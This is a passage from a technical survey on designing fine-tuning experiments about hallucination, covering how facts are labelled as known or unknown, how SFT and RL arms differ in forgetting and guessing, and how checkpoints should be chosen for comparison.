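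"Unknown" is therefore best read as "not produced by this model with these prompts and settings". This is enough to identify which training answers the model would not have given on its own, but not to tell whether the conjectured harm comes from missing facts or from facts the model stores but cannot retrieve.

Invented facts would guarantee that the model has never seen the answer, but results from them may not carry over to real facts. A false claim about a real person, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, contradicts something the model probably knows. Inventing the person as well leaves out the common case where the model recognises a name but lacks one detail about it. Even the form of an invented name matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts about name-like strings made the model forget known facts, while up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost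 no forgetting.

### One set of labels for every arm

Labels made for one model can be wrong for another. Aijaz and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' known facts by dividing the number known to both by the number known to at least one. Between models from different families, the overlap was only 0.16 to 0.61. For unknown facts it was 0.75 to 0.91, partly because most of these obscure facts were unknown to every model. Even two Gemma models of different sizes shared only 40–50% of their known facts. Borrowed labels might therefore identify many unknown facts correctly, but they would be unreliable for choosing known ones.

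The labels also have to be fixed before training. After enough epochs of SFT, the model will answer "Hubbard County" to the Benedict question, and resampling would label that question Known. If researchers re-sorted the test questions with each trained model, the strata would depend on the training objective. An RL arm that recovered many half-forgotten facts would get a larger Known stratum. It would recall the added facts less reliably, so its error rate on Known questions could rise because it had learned to recall more facts. RFT may update its list of training questions between rounds, but the labels used for analysis should stay the same.

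The sorting prompt should suit all the arms. SliCK's 4-shot prompts work for a raw text predictor, but a base model that already follows instructions may behave differently in its usual chat format, for example by declining to answer. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but 5.0% in English. If the model always declines a question, sampling labels it Unknown even if the model could have answered. A prompt that asks for a best guess reduces this problem.

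Reasoning creates a similar mismatch. When Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering, its share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. If a GRPO arm reasons and an SFT arm answers directly, sorting without reasoning will label some questions Unknown that the GRPO arm could have answered before training. The simplest solution is to use one answer format for sorting, training and testing. If the arms must differ, researchers can sort the questions in both formats and check whether their conclusion holds for those that get the same label in both.

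### Errors near the boundaries

Sorting questions with a cut-off can misplace those close to it. A fact that the model gets right with 90% of prompts belongs in MaybeKnown, but it has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of passing all ten greedy tests and being labelled HighlyKnown. When Aijaz and colleagues sorted 5,004 facts again with new samples from the same model, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. If an experiment counted how many weak facts changed category after fine-tuning, the count could be about 40% even if fine-tuning had no effect.

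Sorting questions by the base model's answers leads to regression to the mean. A question lands in an extreme group partly because of its true difficulty and partly by luck, and the luck does not repeat. SliCK's HighlyKnown questions start with perfect greedy accuracy by definition, so on average new prompts can only lower it. If 100 of 1,000 HighlyKnown questions are really 90% reliable and the rest are perfect, the base model will score 99% on a new prompt, and a researcher could mistake the one-point drop for forgetting. Unknown questions have the opposite bias and appear to improve. Researchers can avoid both errors by sorting the questions with one set of answers and measuring the base model's starting accuracy with a new set. The bias affects comparisons between arms less, because both arms use the same questions and labels.

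Random errors in the training labels also make the interaction harder to detect. Suppose that 10% of the questions labelled Unknown are really Known and 5% of those labelled Known are really Unknown. A mix labelled 10% Unknown then contains 13.5% Unknown questions, and one labelled 50% contains 47.5%. The true difference between the mixes is 34 points instead of 40. If SFT's disadvantage grows in proportion to the true share, the 7-point interaction in the invented example would shrink to about 6 points.

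Most checking errors mark a correct answer as wrong, so they do not average out in this way. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed the exact-match test and found that 10 were acceptable, either as paraphrases of the true answer or as broader or narrower versions of it. In a trial by Aijaz and colleagues, adding alternative English names for the answers raised the number of facts classed as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. Strict checking therefore puts some facts in the Unknown category that the model knows under another name.

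Researchers can also use a graded knowledge score instead of categories. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives every example such a score and weights the example by it during training. In a matched-data experiment, researchers could use a score like this in the analysis by plotting the gap between two arms against the base model's share of correct answers.

### Sorting the claims in a long answer

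Researchers have to sort individual claims because a long answer usually mixes facts the base model knows with facts it does not. A training example about dark matter, for instance, may contain seven facts the model knows and one it does not.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, sorted the claims in human-written answers to 3,467 general instructions by whether the base model knew them. A larger model split the answers into 64,301 claims, of which 62% required factual knowledge, and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. Under this rule, 79% of the factual claims were known. The larger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced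 an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

The dark matter answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers from the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewriting removed the 85% claim because SFT on it would have taught the model something it did not know.

SFT on the rewritten answers raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, compared with SFT on the originals. But the model also refused 252 of 500 biographies, up from 4, and its total number of supported claims fell by half. To isolate the effect of known claims, Becker and colleagues then varied their share while keeping the prompts, the training settings and the number of refusals in the training data fixed. They tested the models on the biographies and on WildHalu, a set of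 500 people, places and other subjects that users ask about:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Supported claims, WildHalu | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 51.8% | 97 | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 39.5% | 45 | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 39.1% | 22 | 4 |

Training only on known claims gave the most accurate answers, but reducing the share of known claims from 50% to zero made almost no difference. The conjecture about unknown facts would predict a further decline. Refusals also complicate the result because the percentages cover only the answers the model gave, so a model can raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people. In the main experiment, almost all refusals were about subjects on which ordinary SFT had produced false claims.

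The sets also differed in the number of claims per training answer, because the answers contained too few unknown claims to fill the other two sets. The labels depend heavily on the rule. With stricter or looser thresholds, the known share of the original factual claims ranged from 54% to 85%. Becker and colleagues also found mistakes in individual labels. For example, the rule removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania in 1596 because the base model named the wrong city in three of ten answers, although it gave the right year in nine. Nearly a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer.

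*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) controlled the number of claims directly. It compared four conditions, pairing two sources of training text (Wikipedia and the model's own answers) with two filters. The external filter kept claims that the Wikipedia article supported, and the internal filter kept claims that a probe, a small classifier, classified as true from the model's activations. The internal filter removed more claims, which would have made its training answers shorter, so the researchers cut every condition to the lowest number of surviving claims for each training example. They also added a control that kept the same number of the model's own claims at random.

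For biographies by Mistral-7B, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

| Training text | Filter | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | external (keeps every claim) | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | internal | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own answers | random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own answers | external | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
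| Model's own answers | internal | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The random filter, which did not try to select true or familiar claims, produced 23.8 points of the 47.0-point gain. The internal filter added the other 23.2 points at a similar length and refusal rate. Without the random filter as a control, the whole gain might have looked like an effect of better facts.

On Wikipedia text, where both filters started from claims presumed to be true, the internal filter raised the supported share by 12 points. This fits the view that unfamiliar facts do harm even when they are correct. The same comparison could be made in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, and it favoured the internal filter in all eight, though by as little as 6 points. In the ninth, the probe rejected every Wikipedia claim.

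The control for length counts claims rather than words. Claims that only the internal filter accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, and vague claims are easier to get right than precise ones, so some of the gain may come from vagueness. The probe also doesn't measure knowledge alone, because it was trained on claims labelled by the external filter. The comparison between Wikipedia and the model's own answers is also confounded, because the models trained on Wikipedia ran for ten times as many steps.

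## Training length and the late fitting of unknown facts

Two arms with the same objective and examples can hallucinate at different rates just because one trained for more steps. During SFT, a model usually learns to answer its Known training questions within a few epochs and its Unknown ones much later. In most experiments, hallucination increases as the model learns the Unknown ones.

### Mixing known and unknown questions

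Gekhman and colleagues showed this in 2024, in the same study as their single-category experiment. They varied the share of Unknown questions in PaLM 2-S's training set from none to all, kept the set at 6,142 questions, and again compared early stopping with 50 epochs of training.

A larger share of Unknown questions lowered accuracy at every training length and widened the gap between early stopping and 50 epochs. When half the training questions were Unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. That model never declined a question, so its hallucination rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2%.

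A model has fitted a training example once it answers the example's question correctly. At early stopping, after 5 to 10 epochs, the models had fitted most of their Known examples but only a small fraction of their Unknown ones. They fitted the rest over the remaining epochs, and accuracy on the development set fell.

Later work found the same delay in another model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recall the codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one sample was correct, the model took 2.9 epochs on average to learn the code, compared with 11.4 epochs if none was. Codes that appeared in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epoch. About 30% of the codes that the model had never produced before training remained unlearned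 after 20 epochs.

### Harmful or merely useless

Because every set in the PaLM experiment had 6,142 questions, adding Unknown questions meant removing Known ones. The half-Unknown set contained only 3,071 Known questions, and this shortage could have lowered accuracy even if the Unknown questions had no effect.

To test whether Unknown questions are harmful or just useless, Gekhman and colleagues deleted them from each set and trained new models on what remained. The full and reduced versions of a set contain the same Known questions, so a shortage of Known questions can't explain a difference in accuracy between the models trained on them. Deleting the Unknown questions should raise accuracy if they are harmful and leave it unchanged if they are useless.

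Deleting the Unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at early stopping. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of questions deleted. Unknown examples therefore had little effect while the model had fitted few of them, but reduced accuracy as it fitted the rest.

Deletion also shortens training, because 50 passes over half as many questions take half as many updates. The shorter training is unlikely to explain the result, because the model trained only on MaybeKnown questions received the full number of updates and still lost almost no accuracy.

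Becker and colleagues found that removing unfamiliar facts from long training answers helped OLMo 3 7B as well as Qwen3-4B.

### Predicting accuracy from fitted examples

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how accuracy depends on which examples the model has fitted. They recorded both after each epoch for every data mix and ran a linear regression, which gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|\mathcal{D}|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|\mathcal{D}|}.$$

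$N_{\text{Known}}$ and $N_{\text{Unknown}}$ are the numbers of fitted Known and Unknown examples, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

Suppose two arms train on the same half-Unknown set. One arm has fitted 95% of its Known examples and 10% of its Unknown ones. Since each kind makes up half the set, the shares in the formula are 0.475 and 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is

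$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.475 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 40.0.$$

The other arm has trained for longer and fitted 100% and 90%:

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.45 \approx 36.8.$$

The model trained for longer gets about 3 more questions in every 100 wrong. Both models started from the same base model and trained on the same examples with the same objective, so the gap comes only from how far each had fitted the examples. If the objectives had also differed, researchers could easily have attributed the gap to the objective.

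The formula also gives a rough answer for the two imaginary teams from earlier, one with 4,000 Unknown questions out of 10,000 and the other with 500. If both had used SFT and fitted every example, the predicted accuracies would be 38.0% and 43.4%. Even with no reinforcement learning, the second team's hallucination rate would be more than 5 points lower than the first's.

These predictions are imprecise. For a half-Unknown set, the formula gives an accuracy of at most 40.6%, but the real model reached 43.0% at early stopping. With every example fitted, the formula gives 36.4%, and the real model scored 38.8%. The formula is more accurate about the size of the decline. It predicts a drop of 3.6 points from the 40.0% in the example to a complete fit, and the real model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points after early stopping.

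The data points behind the formula are also not independent, because each run supplied many of them, one per epoch. The number of fitted Unknown examples grows with training time, so the coefficient of −8.3 may include other effects of long training, though the deletion experiment suggests that these are small. Most importantly, the formula describes SFT on one model, so researchers cannot use it to correct a comparison that involves GRPO or a different base model.

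### The same pattern in Qwen and Llama

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They split their questions three ways:

| Questions | Used in training | Meaning of accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 HighlyKnown | yes | how well the model has learned the question format |
| 8,000 Unknown | yes | how many new facts it has learned |
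| Other HighlyKnown | no | how many old facts it still recalls |

In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% within one or two epochs, by which time the model answered nearly all its Known training questions. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86%, 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on Known facts. A penalty on changes in a model's output probabilities prevented most of the loss, even when the model had to learn new facts.

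The model lost more of the facts it had known less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, by contrast, stayed near 14% when the training set included Unknown facts but dropped to 4–5% when it contained only HighlyKnown ones. An SFT arm trained only on well-known facts could therefore do worse on facts the base model barely knows.

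Kaplan and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. This test had only 229 questions, so the exact peak is uncertain.

### When the harm comes early

The harm can begin before the model fits most of its Unknown examples. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. To teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people, they continued its original training on short biographies. They then ran SFT on questions about all four attributes. In each run, they replaced every Known example of one attribute with an Unknown one.

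Accuracy on held-out questions about that attribute was about half what it was after SFT on Known facts alone. The relative drop was 52% after one epoch, 54% after three, 53% after five and 49% after 20. It changed little even though the model had fitted only about half its Unknown examples after three epochs and over 95% after 20.

The loss was much smaller when some Known examples of the same attribute remained in the training set. The PaLM sets that mixed Known and Unknown questions had Known examples of every question type, which may be one reason the harm came later. It cannot be the whole reason, because PaLM 2-S trained only on Unknown questions still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping.

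Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed even earlier damage. They trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. A larger model trained on more varied text may behave differently.

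Comparing these experiments by epoch can be misleading, because an epoch can contain very different amounts of training. Gekhman and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, so one epoch was 48 updates and early stopping came after roughly 240 to 480 updates. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, one epoch was 1,000 updates on batches of 16. The learning rate and the method matter too. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times as high as in the PaLM experiment, and their Llama model learned 98% of 3,000 Unknown facts in 10 epochs. A rule such as "stop after five epochs" therefore doesn't carry over from one experiment to another.

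The order of the examples can also change the result. Dang and colleagues trained a model on Unknown facts first and on Known facts, a fifth of the data, last. The model recalled nearly as much as one trained entirely on Known facts, and more than one trained on the same mixture in random order. Two arms with the same examples, objective and number of updates can therefore hallucinate at different rates.

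### Overwritten facts or a habit of guessing

The harm could come from the habit of guessing described in the old conjecture, from new facts disturbing similar facts already in the model's memory, or from the model running out of room to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested all three explanations by teaching their smallest model which countries invented places are in.

Some of the place names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, at every number tested from a thousand to a million. Accuracy on held-out real places fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but never fell more than about 4 points with random identifiers. If the model had been running out of capacity or had learned a general tendency to guess, both kinds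 of name should have done similar harm.

The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar each kind of name was to real city names inside the base model, on a scale where 1 means that the internal representations point in the same direction. The losses after training on 10,000 facts followed this similarity:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
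|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple mathematical model of memory explains the pattern. It represents each subject $x$ by a vector $k_x$ and each answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$, and it stores all the facts in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top,$$

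where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the answer with the highest score wins. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote the overlap between two vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. If "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is. The model forgets a fact more easily when the correct answer leads by a small margin, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions. A higher learning rate also causes more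 forgetting, so arms with different rates could lose different numbers of old facts. Kaplan and colleagues use the equations only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, since the real network is far more complicated.

The main evidence for a guessing habit comes from questions the model can't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. On familiar ones, it still favoured the correct letter. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions included all four letters, its predictions on unfamiliar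 test questions moved towards an even split among the four.

Kang and colleagues argue that a model which cannot easily link each unfamiliar question to its answer can still lower its loss by learning the best single guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{(x,s)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P,s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $s$ is the target answer or reward for question $x$. Under SFT, the best guess is the distribution of target answers in that set. Under reinforcement learning, it depends on the reward. In their PPO experiments, a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. When declining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when declining earned 0, it increasingly declined. A guessing habit is therefore not specific to SFT.

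The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns facts the model has lost and the other concerns its behaviour when it has no answer. The invented places are strong evidence against a habit so general that it overrides well-known facts in any kind of question, but weaker evidence against a narrower habit. A model trained on a million random identifiers could learn to guess only when it sees such a name, and accuracy on real places would not reveal this. Detecting the habit would require asking the model about real places it does not know and letting it decline to answer.

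Gekhman and colleagues also tested their models on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. Fitting Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these questions by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to answer without relying on what they knew.

Shared wording may account for part of this spread. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown people, its accuracy fell by 17–19% on similarly worded questions and by 6–7% on differently worded ones, whether or not the meaning was the same. The model also paid less attention to the person's name, and limiting changes in attention reduced the errors. A model that partly ignores whom a question is about has to rely more on the question's wording, so forgetting and guessing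 may be hard to separate in this case. However, Zucchet and colleagues found that attention was stable in their small model and reproduced the forgetting in a network without attention, so changes in attention can't be the only cause.

Pletenev and colleagues found that after their model learned new facts, it lost some old ones and declined fewer questions. When the training data favoured certain answers, the model also gave those answers too often.

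Early stopping may protect old facts without preventing guesses about unknown ones. If a model learns to guess because it has not yet fitted its Unknown examples, the habit could form well before the forgetting starts. The deletion experiment could not have detected this, because its models were not trained to decline and answered either way.

GRPO mostly skips unknown facts, so it should overwrite fewer existing facts than SFT on the same questions. But a 0-or-1 reward favours a lucky guess over a refusal, so GRPO could still make a model guess more often.

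## Choosing which checkpoints to compare

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers must choose one to represent each arm. Because the harm from unknown facts often comes late in training, this choice can affect which arm appears to hallucinate less.

In their experiment with Alpaca instructions, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on the same 15,000 examples in two ways. One arm used standard SFT. The other added self-distillation, a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. After each epoch they measured accuracy on held-out facts that the base model knew:

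| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Standard SFT led by 2.2 points after three epochs and trailed by 5.7 after five. With each arm at its best epoch, standard SFT led by 1.7 points. The test was small, so gaps of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The arms were probably about level at their best epochs, and standard SFT had probably fallen behind by the end.

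Six rules for choosing checkpoints answer six different questions:

| Rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | Which complete recipe gives the better model? | one arm may have trained for much longer |
| Equal steps or tokens | What does each objective do with the same amount of training? | the faster learner may look worse because it has learned more unknown facts |
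| Best development score | How good is each arm if training stops at the right time? | harm that comes later drops out of the comparison |
| Equal fit on Known examples | Which arm makes more errors once both have learned the task? | Known fit soon reaches its maximum and stays there |
| Equal fit on Unknown examples | Which arm does more harm for the same number of new facts? | learning fewer new facts may be how an objective prevents harm |
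| Equal KL divergence | Which arm does more harm for the same change in its answers? | changing less may be how an objective prevents harm |

### Last step, equal steps and equal tokens

Using the last step prevents researchers from picking a favorable checkpoint afterwards, but they still choose how long each run lasts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), a study of how models use supplied text, ran GRPO for 200 steps, SFT for two epochs and DPO for three. A difference between the final models could come from the objectives or from these training lengths.

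Chaudhry also evaluated every run at its last step. GRPO took 300 steps, while single-round RFT took between 1,664 and 6,920. Giving both methods 300 steps would still have left their training unequal, because each GRPO step used 64 sampled answers and each RFT step used about 16.

Comparing checkpoints at equal steps can penalise the method that learns faster, even when every step uses the same amount of data. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran SFT at two learning rates. The model forgot less at the lower rate, but even after ten epochs it had not reached the new-task accuracy achieved at the higher rate. Comparing only forgetting after a fixed number of epochs would have favoured the lower rate, although the model had learned less.

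In *Objective Matters* (January 2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six objectives at equal token budgets: SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning adds a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the request. They measured safety rather than hallucination, using the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

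With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under all six objectives. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the success rates had diverged, with the steepest rise under SFT and the lowest rate under ORPO. Someone who stopped the experiment at 50,000 tokens would have concluded that the objective hardly mattered.

Averaging over budgets gives yet another result. For Llama models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT averaged a success rate of 8.5% and SFT with the KL penalty averaged 11.5%, even though SFT's rate rose more steeply.

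The two models also learned different amounts from the same number of tokens. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems and the inoculation model solved 73.5%. Their jailbreak rates were 8.7% and 9.3%, respectively. ORPO's rate might be slightly lower partly because the model had learned less.

Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed, but DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe rejected answers, and two other objectives changed the prompts. All six objectives used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The result most relevant to hallucination is on TruthfulQA, where scores stayed fairly stable for most objectives as training continued.

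### The best development score

Comparing early-stopped checkpoints suits a developer who would stop at the best checkpoint anyway, but it doesn't measure the effects of longer training. In the PaLM experiment, Unknown examples did almost no damage before early stopping. If researchers had compared only early-stopped checkpoints, they could have wrongly concluded that an objective that prevents the later damage had no effect.

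The best checkpoint may also have failed to learn what the developer wanted. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model recalled old facts best before it had learned most of the new ones, so a team that needs the new facts can't use that checkpoint.

The choice of development set can favour one arm. A set containing only HighlyKnown questions would favour checkpoints from before the forgetting starts, whereas one with many WeaklyKnown questions could favour later ones. Researchers should therefore draw the development and test questions from the same pool, with the same share of each stratum, and remove any that ask for a fact in the training data. The labels on the development questions should stay fixed, like those on the test questions. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, for example, the smallest base model answered 1,089 of 4,000 factual items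 correctly from memory, and every arm trained from that model used the same list of known items.

The development score should measure the outcome that the experiment reports. In the Alpaca experiment, Kaplan and colleagues selected the fourth epoch because a judge model chose the answers most often at that point. By then, standard SFT's factual accuracy had fallen 6.6 points from its peak. They used the same epoch for a third arm, which updated only part of the network, although the judge had chosen that arm's answers most often after the second epoch (50.3%, against 47.2% after the fourth). To treat the arms equally, researchers should apply the same selection rule to each arm, even if this results in different epochs.

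Each arm also needs the same number of candidate checkpoints, spread evenly over its run, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.4 points and all the checkpoints are equally good. If the errors were independent, the best of ten scores would be about 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.2. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller. Scoring the selected checkpoint on separate test questions removes this bias, but an arm with more checkpoints still has more chances to include a good one.

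### Equal fit on Known or Unknown examples

Matching on Known examples compares the arms after both have learned how to answer the questions. Chen, Razin and colleagues used a similar rule for a version of SFT that resamples its training answers every epoch. They trained it until its accuracy on the new task matched that of ordinary SFT, and found little or no forgetting.

On factual questions, Known fit stops changing early. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, it was near its maximum by the second epoch and still at 99% at the end, after the model had forgotten many held-out facts. Matching checkpoints on Known fit could therefore pair the second epoch with the fiftieth. A better rule is to compare the first checkpoint at which each arm has fitted, say, 95% of its Known examples.

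Matching on Unknown examples can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. In the invented example with 50% Unknown questions, SFT had a hallucination rate of 28% and RL 19%. Suppose that SFT had by then learned 90% of its Unknown facts and RL only 10%. Suppose also that SFT's rate was 21% at an earlier checkpoint, when it too had learned 10%. The 9-point difference then splits into two parts:

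$$28 - 19 = (28 - 21) + (21 - 19) = 7 + 2.$$

The matched comparison keeps only 2 of the 9 points. The other 7 appeared as SFT went on to learn more Unknown facts. If RL reduces hallucination by slowing or preventing that learning, those 7 points are part of its effect. Unknown fit is a mediator, like the filter in RFT and GRPO. A team choosing between the two recipes therefore needs the 9-point figure. The 2-point figure is useful for finding out whether RL does less harm when it learns the same number of new facts.

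Even the narrower comparison is imperfect, because arms that have learned the same number of facts may have learned different ones. The facts learned under GRPO may be ones that were already partly encoded in the base model.

Sometimes no match exists. If GRPO never samples the correct answers to questions like the one about Benedict, its Unknown fit stays near zero. SFT's fit is that low only at the very start of training, possibly before the model has learned the answer format. Researchers should then report that the arms don't overlap in Unknown fit, since any estimate at equal fit would rest on extrapolation.

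### Equal KL divergence from the base model

With $\pi_0$ as the base model, the average KL divergence over questions is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

$D$ takes the two models in the opposite order from the usual RL penalty, so it grows most when the trained model gives low probability to answers that the base model often gave.

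Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that $D$, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on $D$ alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. RL forgot less than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task, and its models also stayed closer to the base model.

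The SFT and RL arms used the same questions but different answers. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, so RL's advantage could come from training on the model's own answers.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even number was a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Here $D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When they chose the correct labels that kept $D$ lowest, the network forgot even less with SFT than with RL.

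If $D$ fully determined forgetting, two arms with equal $D$ would forget equally, even if their objectives differed. RL could still be the safer choice, because it reaches the same accuracy with a smaller $D$. $D$ is therefore a mediator too, and matching checkpoints on it could remove the whole effect of the objective.

Chen, Razin and colleagues later found a weaker link between $D$ and forgetting. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. When they trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, SFT on the model's own correct answers gave a $D$ of 896 and a loss of 19.5 points on other tasks. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a slightly smaller $D$, 847, but a larger loss, 29.5 points.

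Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that an RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it seems, because their RL run started from the SFT model, and so had received more training, and because they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. Still, the result makes divergence a risky substitute for measuring forgetting. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, uses divergence as a proxy for forgetting but also reports benchmark scores.

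Matching on $D$ creates another problem when the training data contain unknown facts. Suppose the base model gives "Hubbard County" almost no probability, and SFT raises it to 90% while shrinking the probability of every other answer in proportion. The divergence on this question is then $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$, even if the model has forgotten nothing. A GRPO model that never learns the fact can keep a divergence near zero. Matching on $D$ over the training questions therefore partly matches the models on Unknown fit. Measuring $D$ on held-out Known questions avoids this, but a large value there may reflect the forgetting itself.

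### Plotting whole training curves

Researchers can answer a different question with each rule, so they should save checkpoints throughout training and report whole curves. For each arm, one plot can show the hallucination rate, Known fit and Unknown fit against training steps or tokens. Yang and colleagues instead plot accuracy against the percentage of each method's training completed. This makes the curves' shapes easy to compare, but the halfway point can represent very different amounts of training for SFT and GRPO.

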